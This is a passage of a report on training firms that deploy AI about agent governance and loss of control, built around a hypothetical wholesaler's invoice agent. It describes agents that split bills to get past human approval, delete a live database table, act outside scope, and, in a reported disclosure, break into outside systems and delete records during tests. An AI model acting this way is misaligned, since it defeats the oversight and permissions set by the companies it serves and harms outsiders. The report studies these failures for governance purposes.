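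Average maturity and complaints about training both rose between the two surveys. Perhaps companies only discover what their staff don't know once they try to put controls in place. In that case, a company that reports a training gap could be more mature than one that doesn't.

McKinsey's finding on who is responsible for AI has similar problems. Organisations that gave this responsibility to specialist governance staff, or to internal audit and ethics teams, averaged 2.6 for maturity, compared with 1.8 for those where nobody was clearly responsible. Large companies in regulated industries are more likely to have such teams, and they may also have had better data and risk management before they adopted AI.

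Part of the difference may come from how McKinsey calculates the score. Governance is one of the five dimensions, and naming an owner is a governance practice. If having an owner raised a company's governance score by two levels and changed nothing else, the average would rise by 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4, assuming the dimensions count equally. That is half of the reported gap. The other half could reflect useful work by owners, such as getting a budget for an emergency stop, but careful companies may also be more likely to appoint owners, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

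### Controls on agents

To keep control of its payment agent, the wholesaler would need to know that the agent exists, restrict its access, approve its riskier actions, record what it does, be able to stop it, and undo and report its mistakes. Surveys from two professional bodies cover most of these measures.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit for the security industry, surveyed 418 IT and security staff for Token Security (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), 285 for Strata Identity (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) and 228 respondents for Aembit (Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, 2026). All three sponsors sell ways to manage agents' access and helped write the questions.

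ISACA's *AI pulse poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026) reports the largest poll, of more than 3,400 professionals in audit, security, privacy and related jobs. ISACA sells AI credentials, so it too gains if companies feel unprepared.

| Practice | What it would mean for the wholesaler | Adoption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent inventory | A list of every agent and its owner | 21% keep one in real time | Cloud Security Alliance, for Strata |
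| Narrow permissions | A login that can pay bills but not edit bank details | 74% say agents often get more access than they need | Cloud Security Alliance, for Aembit |
| Human approval | A clerk checks payments before they leave | 36% say people approve most AI actions first | ISACA |
| Activity logs | A record that separates the agent's actions from the clerk's | 28% can reliably trace agents' actions in all their systems | Cloud Security Alliance, for Strata |
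| Shutdown | Somebody can halt a payment run halfway | 12% have a documented process and test it regularly | ISACA |
| Rollback | The company can restore records and recover payments | No comparable figure | |
| Incident reporting | Staff can tell the board and the bank what happened | 43% are fairly or completely confident they could investigate and explain a serious incident | ISACA |

In the Token survey, 82% of respondents had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. The Cloud Security Alliance's headline is that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents, but the survey figure counts companies that had found such agents, not companies that still have them. Discoveries can even be a good sign, because a company has to look for unknown agents to find them. It is more worrying that only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Without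 one, if the wholesaler switched to a new payment agent, the old one might keep its login and its permission to edit supplier records.

Agents often borrow an identity as well as permissions. In the Aembit survey, 43% of organisations let agents use shared service accounts and 31% let them operate as a human user. If the wholesaler's agent used the clerk's login, the log would show the clerk approving payments that the clerk had never seen. An investigator would have to work out who did what from the timing. This may partly explain why 68% of respondents said they couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's.

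Companies usually reserve human approval for riskier actions. In the Token survey, 53% let agents do low-risk tasks alone and have people review the rest, 24% keep a person involved in most tasks, and 13% let agents run fully autonomously. The wholesaler is in the first group, so split invoices can get past its human review.

In the same survey, 38% of respondents said that when an agent exceeds its scope, the action needs a human's approval, 24% said the company logs it, and only 11% said the system blocks it automatically. None of these measures would help with the split invoices unless somebody had defined splitting as out of scope.

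Human checks also protect less than their adoption figure suggests. In the "AI employee" experiment, managers missed many of the errors they were shown. Companies may also lack the checks they think they have. Fifth Quadrant's *Turning responsible AI into practice* reports that 58% of Australian organisations were confident in their human oversight of AI, but only 23% had fully implemented it.

### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

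More than half of ISACA's respondents (56%) didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system during a security incident, while 32% thought it would take an hour or less and 7% thought it would take longer. Some of the uncertainty may reflect who was answering, since a privacy officer has little reason to know how to stop a payment run. But IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports that 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented shutdown process, and a process that auditors and security staff don't know about is unlikely to work well in an incident at night.

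ISACA (2026) reported in a summary that 12% of companies had a documented process for deactivating AI and tested it regularly. Candidates for the AIGP certification have to know that a company needs a policy for deactivating AI, but a written policy alone wouldn't put a company in that 12%. Testing takes a few hours of someone's time and may interrupt a system that is earning money.

More companies seem to have the technical means to stop an agent than a rehearsed procedure for doing so. In the Aembit survey, 49% said they would contain an agent by disabling its identity or revoking its access, and 42% by shutting down the computing environment it runs in. Revoking access is quick if the agent has its own account, but if it shares one with the payroll software, doing so might also stop wages from being paid, and the person on duty may hesitate.

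Kiteworks, which sells data security software, reports in *AI Agent Governance Gap Confirmed by Three 2026 Surveys* that 459 organisations had adopted an average of about seven of the 19 AI governance capabilities it measured. The least common were kill switches and purpose binding, which restricts an agent to the purpose its owner approved.

These figures don't cover rollback, and neither does the AIGP outline. Rollback may be difficult to survey because whether it is possible depends on the action. The wholesaler can restore yesterday's supplier records from a backup, but it needs a bank's help to recover a payment and can't take back an email that a supplier has read. It would be more useful to ask a company which of its agent's actions it can't reverse, since those most need approval beforehand.

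Companies also disagree about who would be responsible for a failure. In ISACA's poll, 28% of respondents said the board or executives, 18% the head of technology and 13% the head of security, while 20% didn't know. At the wholesaler, a clerk who noticed the split invoices would have to find out whom to call before reporting them.

### Less interested sources

Governments have less reason than security vendors to exaggerate these gaps, but the figures they publish or sponsor aren't much better. In Fifth Quadrant's self-assessment, 45% of organisations had a committee for AI risk or governance. Only 17% had oversight designed for systems that learn or act autonomously, and 20% had robust processes for detecting unintended consequences and declining performance after launch. The organisations volunteered, so they were probably keener on responsible AI than most.

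Official figures suggest that AI policies are fairly common among British businesses and technical measures less so. Only 17% of businesses that use AI have no policy on it, according to the *UK business data survey 2026* (2026), and 56% of large businesses have a formal written one. The *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* found that 24% of businesses using, adopting or considering AI had security measures for its risks. The share among users may be higher, because the 24% figure also covers businesses that were only considering AI and had nothing yet to protect.

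Deloitte, which sells help with AI governance, gets a similar result for agents. Its *AI agents scaling faster* reports that about 80% of the organisations surveyed lack mature governance for them. The survey had 3,235 respondents in 24 countries, according to GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents*. Mature governance includes boundaries on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring and audit trails. This is a demanding standard, and a company with good logs but no real-time monitoring might reasonably say it falls short.

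Scores that combine many practices can make companies look better prepared than they are. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) covers 418 organisations that already use AI or are introducing it. It awards two points for each of 45 practices an organisation has adopted and one point for each it plans to adopt. An organisation that planned to adopt all 45 but had adopted none would get half the available points, a score of 50 out of 100. That is seven points above the average and enough to be classed as "Implementing".

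### ISO/IEC 42001 certification

Uptake of ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, is harder to measure. Certification is less common among companies that use AI only internally, according to BDO's *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust*. This makes commercial sense, because customers may ask a company that sells them an AI product for a certificate, but they have no reason to ask how a wholesaler pays its suppliers. An AI agent making those payments could still do a lot of damage, so demand for certificates is a poor guide to where companies need better control.

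In the second of two stages of an ISO 42001 audit, auditors spend one to three weeks interviewing staff, watching processes and collecting evidence, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework*. The certificate lasts three years, with a further audit in each of the second and third. A vendor could replace the model inside the wholesaler's agent several times between audits, so the wholesaler would have to repeat its own tests in the meantime.

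### New York's bias audits

New York City has tried to make employers act on bias in hiring, a well-known AI risk. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers that use it must pay an independent auditor to test it every year for differences between sexes and between racial groups, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. If managers' familiarity with a risk were enough to produce good practice, employers should handle this one well.

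Few employers have visibly complied. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found that 18 had posted an audit (5%) and 13 a notice to applicants (3%). *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger search, which had found 116 audits by early November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% use software to track applicants. Not all of that software falls under the law, so companies without a public audit aren't necessarily breaking it.

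Nobody outside a company can measure lawbreaking, because the employer largely decides whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. The investigators call the result "null compliance", where a missing audit could mean that an employer broke the law, used no such tool or decided that its tool was exempt.

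The required test is also narrow. For each group, the auditor divides the tool's selection rate by its rate for the group selected most often. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.50, or 0.84, which is above the threshold. But the test leaves out applicants who don't state their sex. If 20 more women had applied without stating theirs, and the tool had rejected them all, it would have advanced 42 of 120 women, or 35%, and the ratio for all applicants would be 0.70.

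Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often push a tool below the threshold. They also criticise audits that used test data and measures that don't reflect how employers use the tools. The law doesn't require audits to cover age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a very bad result and still comply, although older discrimination laws would apply. Employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published audit might help someone sue for much more.

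The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also called the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so compliance may improve.

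The employers that did comply learned how their software treats different sexes and racial groups. They didn't have to find out whether it rejected qualified people at random or whether anyone could switch it off.

### Damage from a company's own agents

In August 2026, Enterprise Management Associates found that security staff at 65% of the companies it surveyed had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*. Nearly 29% of the companies reported measurable harm, such as lost money or exposed data, and 36% reported a near miss. Enterprise Management Associates did the research for Cequence Security, a vendor.

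The figure was also 65% in the Token survey, this time for companies that had experienced an incident involving an agent in the past year. The reported consequences included exposed data (61%), disruption (43%) and financial losses (35%). By contrast, only 8% of organisations told McKinsey they had experienced an AI incident. Near misses can't explain the difference, because every company with an incident in the Token survey reported some material effect. Security staff may see more incidents than the people who run AI governance, or they may count smaller events as incidents. The difference may also depend on who responded, since people who deal with agents every day are probably more likely to answer a survey about them.

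Unlike these totals, individual cases can show which missing practice let the damage happen. The consulting firm that gave the Australian government a report with invented material needed somebody to look up the references before the report went out. The airline whose chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares needed to compare the chatbot's answers with its own fare rules. A checklist that included inaccuracy should have required both checks, whereas one limited to bias, privacy and security would have required neither.

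Neither of those systems was an agent. The table gives a hypothetical example at the wholesaler for each of the three kinds of damage in the Token survey.

| Damage | What the agent does | Missing practice | Would a bias, privacy or security checklist require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed data | Emails one supplier's bank details to another | Narrow permissions | Yes, for both privacy and security |
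| Disruption | Marks hundreds of suppliers as duplicates and blocks them, so deliveries stop | Shutdown and rollback | Partly, since a security checklist would probably require backups |
| Financial loss | Splits bills to avoid approval and pays some that are wrong | A search of the logs for split bills, and a daily cap | Probably not, although a financial auditor might ask for both |

A bias checklist is almost no help in these examples. A security checklist helps much more, and a company that followed one carefully would have most of the tools it needs to contain an agent: an inventory, restricted logins, logs and a way to revoke access. But the company would be less likely to look for the split invoices, because the agent has permission to make each of those payments and no intruder is involved.

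## Whether deploying firms should be taught about loss of control

A company with a good security checklist would probably still miss the split invoices, which is one reason to teach its managers about loss of control. But executives spend few hours on AI training, and covering misbehaving agents leaves less time for discrimination or leaked data. The best reasons for leaving severe loss of control out of a course don't apply to loss of control within a firm, so the two need separate treatment.

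### The case for the present emphasis

In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues note that privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud already harm people daily. One of their experts gives the example of statistical models that overestimate kidney function in certain groups, whose members are then less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting for one. A hospital could look for this error by giving a sample of patients from each group a more accurate test.

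Deployers are also legally liable for many of these harms. The airline whose chatbot misinformed a customer was held liable, and data protection authorities can fine a company that mishandles personal data. A course can therefore teach specifics, such as what to test and whom to notify.

If courses should concentrate on what deployers can change, they should spend less time on copyright than on an agent's permissions. A deployer can do little about copyright beyond monitoring what its staff publish and negotiating a contract that makes the vendor pay if a copyright owner sues.

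Inaccuracy, which the usual trio leaves out, fits much better. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a sepsis prediction tool made by the health software company Epic. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. The problem was the tool's accuracy, not a loss of control over it. Hospitals needed to check how well it worked on their own patients, and managers can learn to ask for that check.

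Severe loss of control is different because deployers have little influence over it. A safeguard that a developer builds into a model can protect everyone who uses the model. Saeri and colleagues argue that deployers would act too late, or on too small a scale, to stop the worst harms. One of their experts thinks only governments and other rule-makers can efficiently reduce the competitive pressure between developers. Teaching the wholesaler's staff about superintelligence would not make any developer more careful.

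Estimates of the danger also vary widely. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, while the Delphi experts gave about 17% for misalignment alone. Definitions explain part of the gap, since the tournaments' threshold was 800 million deaths, far above the Delphi study's. Even so, a finance director could reasonably doubt that the subject belongs in a short course.

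None of this is a good reason to leave out loss of control within a firm. Companies already report being harmed by their own agents. They can also do more than anyone else to prevent it, because the wholesaler, not the developer, decides whether its agent may edit bank details. Anyone who defends the present emphasis because it covers real harms that deployers can reduce should also want to include this one.

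### What deployers control

One of the Delphi experts recalls a story from social media about a coding agent that deleted a table from a company's live database while working through its own list of subtasks. The expert considers this misalignment because the agent's subtask conflicted with what its users wanted, and estimates that such an incident would likely cost a small company thousands of dollars. Someone at the company, rather than the model's developer, had let the agent change the live database.

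The experts' responsibility ratings support teaching deployers about such cases. The table uses deployers' average scores, which Saeri and colleagues report in their study of company documents. A score of 4 means "highly responsible" and 5 means "primarily responsible".

| Bias, privacy and intellectual property | Score | Closest to loss of control | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 4.3 | Multi-agent risks | 4.7 |
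| Unequal performance | 4.3 | Loss of human agency | 4.2 |
| Loss of privacy | 4.3 | Dangerous capabilities | 4.1 |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 4.0 | AI misalignment | 3.8 |
| **Average** | **4.2** | **Average** | **4.2** |

On average, the experts hold deployers as responsible for the risks closest to loss of control as for the risks that managers' training usually covers. Even the score for misalignment is close to "highly responsible". But deployers' scores for all 23 risks range only from 3.7 to 4.7, so the experts may simply have tended to give high scores.

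The high score for multi-agent risks makes sense. If the wholesaler's agent and a supplier's agent come from different developers, neither developer may know that the two are revising invoices together overnight. The companies that connected the agents can best limit what the agents can agree to.

These scores can't show who ought to act. Experts gave a single score covering whether an actor has a duty to deal with a risk, whether it is able to, and whether it helps cause the harm, so a 4.7 could reflect any of the three. Different experts scored different rows of the table, so differences of a tenth or two between rows mean little. Saeri and colleagues think disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so more data wouldn't resolve it.

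Saeri and colleagues also warn that when many people share responsibility for a risk, each may leave it to the others. A course that told deployers they were responsible for misalignment in general could give developers an excuse to neglect it. Saeri and colleagues would keep the main responsibility with developers and governments and treat deployers as an extra layer of defence. The wholesaler would then cap payments and watch for split bills, while the vendor would remain responsible for an agent that splits them.

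### What buyers can ask for

Deployers also choose which AI products to buy. Saeri and colleagues point out that large companies' choices about AI spread to other firms through procurement. This could matter because a developer that slows down to work on safety bears the cost itself, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Customers willing to pay for safer products would help offset that cost.

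The wholesaler is too small to influence a developer by itself, but it could add a few questions to the ones that buyers already ask about security:

- Can we stop the agent without the vendor's help?
- Will the vendor tell us before it changes the underlying model?
- Does the log separate the agent's actions from our employees' actions?
- Which failures at other customers will the vendor tell us about?

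Finance directors who have never heard of reward hacking can also encourage it. If they compare invoice agents only by how fast the agents clear bills, vendors have a reason to tune their products in the way that led the wholesaler's agent to split bills, and buyers may pay more for agents that do this.

There is little direct evidence that customers' questions change how developers behave. The nearest evidence is from climate policy. Saeri and colleagues cite research that found listed British companies cut their emissions by about 8%, relative to European peers, after the law required them to disclose emissions in their annual reports. But those companies were responding to a legal requirement, and emissions are much easier to count than an agent's evasions.

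Saeri and colleagues come close to advocating training on these risks. They propose that every large company report on a few common AI risks, and that companies that deploy AI also report on multi-agent risks. A company could hardly report well on multi-agent risks without someone who understands how agents interact. In MIT Sloan's article for managers, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, also complains about how organisations treat AI risk. His complaint is a reason to teach executives about a wider range of risks, though it doesn't show how much time each risk deserves.

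### Harm from other companies' models

In 2026, AI models damaged companies that had not deployed them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. It also noted that OpenAI had just reported a breakout by its own models from an isolated test environment. In September, Anthropic described a fourth incident and gave more detail about the damage:

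- One model downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Another published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security vendor's database.
- A third broke into unrelated companies' accounts before it stopped.
- The fourth, an early version of a model, also broke into outside systems.

The fourth intrusion happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, so it couldn't have warned the victims before then. It says it has now notified everyone affected.

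By the definitions used here, this was loss of control within a firm, because the models acted in ways that their developer didn't promptly detect or stop. But the harm fell on outsiders, so deployers have a stake in how carefully developers test their models, even if they never buy from those developers.

The incidents are weaker evidence that a lesson on misalignment would protect a deployer. The victims needed backups, restricted logins and a way to notice intruders, which any security course would recommend. Anthropic also ran the tests without the safeguards it builds into released models, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. An instructor would be exaggerating if they used the incidents to predict what a purchased invoice agent will do.

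They do suggest a small change to a company's incident plan. Most plans presumably assume that an intruder is a criminal or a spy. Here the other party was a well-known company that might call months later to explain what its model had done. Somebody should know to take that call seriously, ask for the records and check which data the model changed.

### Resilience as an alternative

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a position that fits neither side neatly. They expect AI to transform society, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast this happens. They want serious reform of existing institutions. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they treat alignment as one defence among many and call resilience the most neglected. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*,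 published in the same newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that AI's benefits and risks are "realized when AI is deployed".

If this is right, deployers matter a great deal. A course based on this view would probably spend little time on why a model might pursue the wrong goal and more on how the company would cope if one did. The wholesaler's managers might practise paying suppliers by hand for a week. They might also change the company's rules so that a clerk who sees something wrong can halt the agent without first finding a director.

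This preparation is useful whether an agent is misaligned, hacked or badly configured, and executives don't need an opinion about superintelligence to see its value. Its weakness is that resilience depends on recovery, and in severe loss of control, by definition, people have no clear way to regain control.

How much deployers' resilience matters in the severe scenario depends on how it would begin. If a single very capable system escaped from its developer, the wholesaler's week of manual payments would make almost no difference. But one Delphi expert describes a slower route, in which society comes to rely so heavily on millions of interacting agents that people can't "just turn it off". Deployers would add to that reliance each time they dismissed the last employee who knew how to do a job without AI. In that case, keeping a manual alternative would help prevent severe loss of control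 as well as speed up recovery from smaller failures.

Another expert thinks that, over the next five years, many narrow agents with small misalignments are more likely than one misaligned superintelligence. If that is right, deployers are more relevant, but the forecast is one person's judgement.

### Whether severe risks distract from present harms

Some critics worry that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that are already happening. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers. It also argues that wealthy countries' focus on existential risk encourages more investment in the digital economy while those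 countries ignore people who are already suffering.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which 10,800 participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risks, and headlines about catastrophe did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

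This is good evidence against a simple version of the worry, in which people have a fixed amount of concern, so fear of one danger leaves less for others. But the participants were members of the public reading headlines, so the result may not hold for managers taking a course.

Managers also have limited time and money. They can worry more about catastrophe without worrying less about bias, but they can't spend the same £10,000 on both a bias audit and a shutdown test. In the experiment by Cuéllar and colleagues, reading about proposed AI law led managers to move part of a hypothetical budget to strategy, mostly from training and software. So new information can shift spending even if managers stay just as concerned about everything else.

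The trial of two four-hour courses proposed earlier could test this if each manager supervised a payment run and also reviewed a shortlist from a hiring tool that rejects too many women. If managers who had learned about loss of control were worse at spotting the bias, the critics would have evidence that the topic displaces attention to bias in practice. The comparison would be fair because both courses spend the same time on bias.

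### Two versions of a two-hour module

Suppose the wholesaler's executives have two hours for AI risk. The table shows how someone who favours the present emphasis and someone who wants more on loss of control might each divide the time. The minutes are illustrative and don't come from any existing course. The last column gives the smaller of the two figures, which is the time both would accept.

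| Topic | Present emphasis | More on loss of control | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI systems the company has and what they can access | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Testing for discrimination | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Personal and confidential data | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Copyright and who pays if someone sues | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Checking accuracy on the company's own cases | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Attacks and fraud | 10 | 10 | 10 |
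| Agents' permissions, caps and approvals | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Practice in stopping a system and undoing its work | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Other companies' agents and models | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Severe loss of control | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total minutes** | **120** | **120** | **80** |

The two versions share 80 minutes, or two-thirds of the module. Someone who cares mainly about privacy should still want to limit agents' permissions, because an agent can't leak files it has no access to. Practice in stopping a system is also useful to a company that discovers its hiring tool is rejecting women. The versions differ most in how much time they give to discrimination and to the stopping exercise.

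A well-chosen exercise could narrow even these differences. Suppose the instructor tells the executives that a sole trader has complained because the agent flagged her as a fraudster. A clerk looks into it and finds 30 similar cases, most of them suppliers with foreign names. While checking the log, the clerk also notices a run of payments just below £5,000. The executives have 25 minutes to decide:

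- whether to halt the agent, and who has the authority to do it
- which payments the bank might still return
- what to tell the suppliers it flagged, and whether a regulator needs to know
- how to pay everyone else while the agent is off

The exercise covers discrimination, data protection, loss of control and resilience in the same 25 minutes, so the instructor doesn't have to choose between them. Executives would also see that one halt can stop two kinds of harm, although they would need separate tests to find the cause of each.

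Starting with an ordinary payment run may hold executives' attention better than starting with extinction, because a finance director already knows what a missed payment run would do to the company. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that public concern about AI rises when messages focus on nearby harms such as lost jobs. However, they wanted to mobilise the public rather than train executives, and alarm is a poor measure of whether someone has learned to halt an agent.

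In five minutes, an instructor could define severe loss of control, explain that estimates of its likelihood differ widely, and say that developers and governments have the main responsibility for preventing it. The instructor could then ask which AI systems the wholesaler could no longer operate without. Most of its executives would need no further teaching on the subject.

Some deployers need longer teaching about loss of control. The Delphi experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors, and one suggested that AI agents reacting in similar ways could set off a financial meltdown. The wholesaler can switch off its agent and pay its suppliers by hand, but a bank that switched off its payment agents might leave thousands of companies unable to pay anyone.
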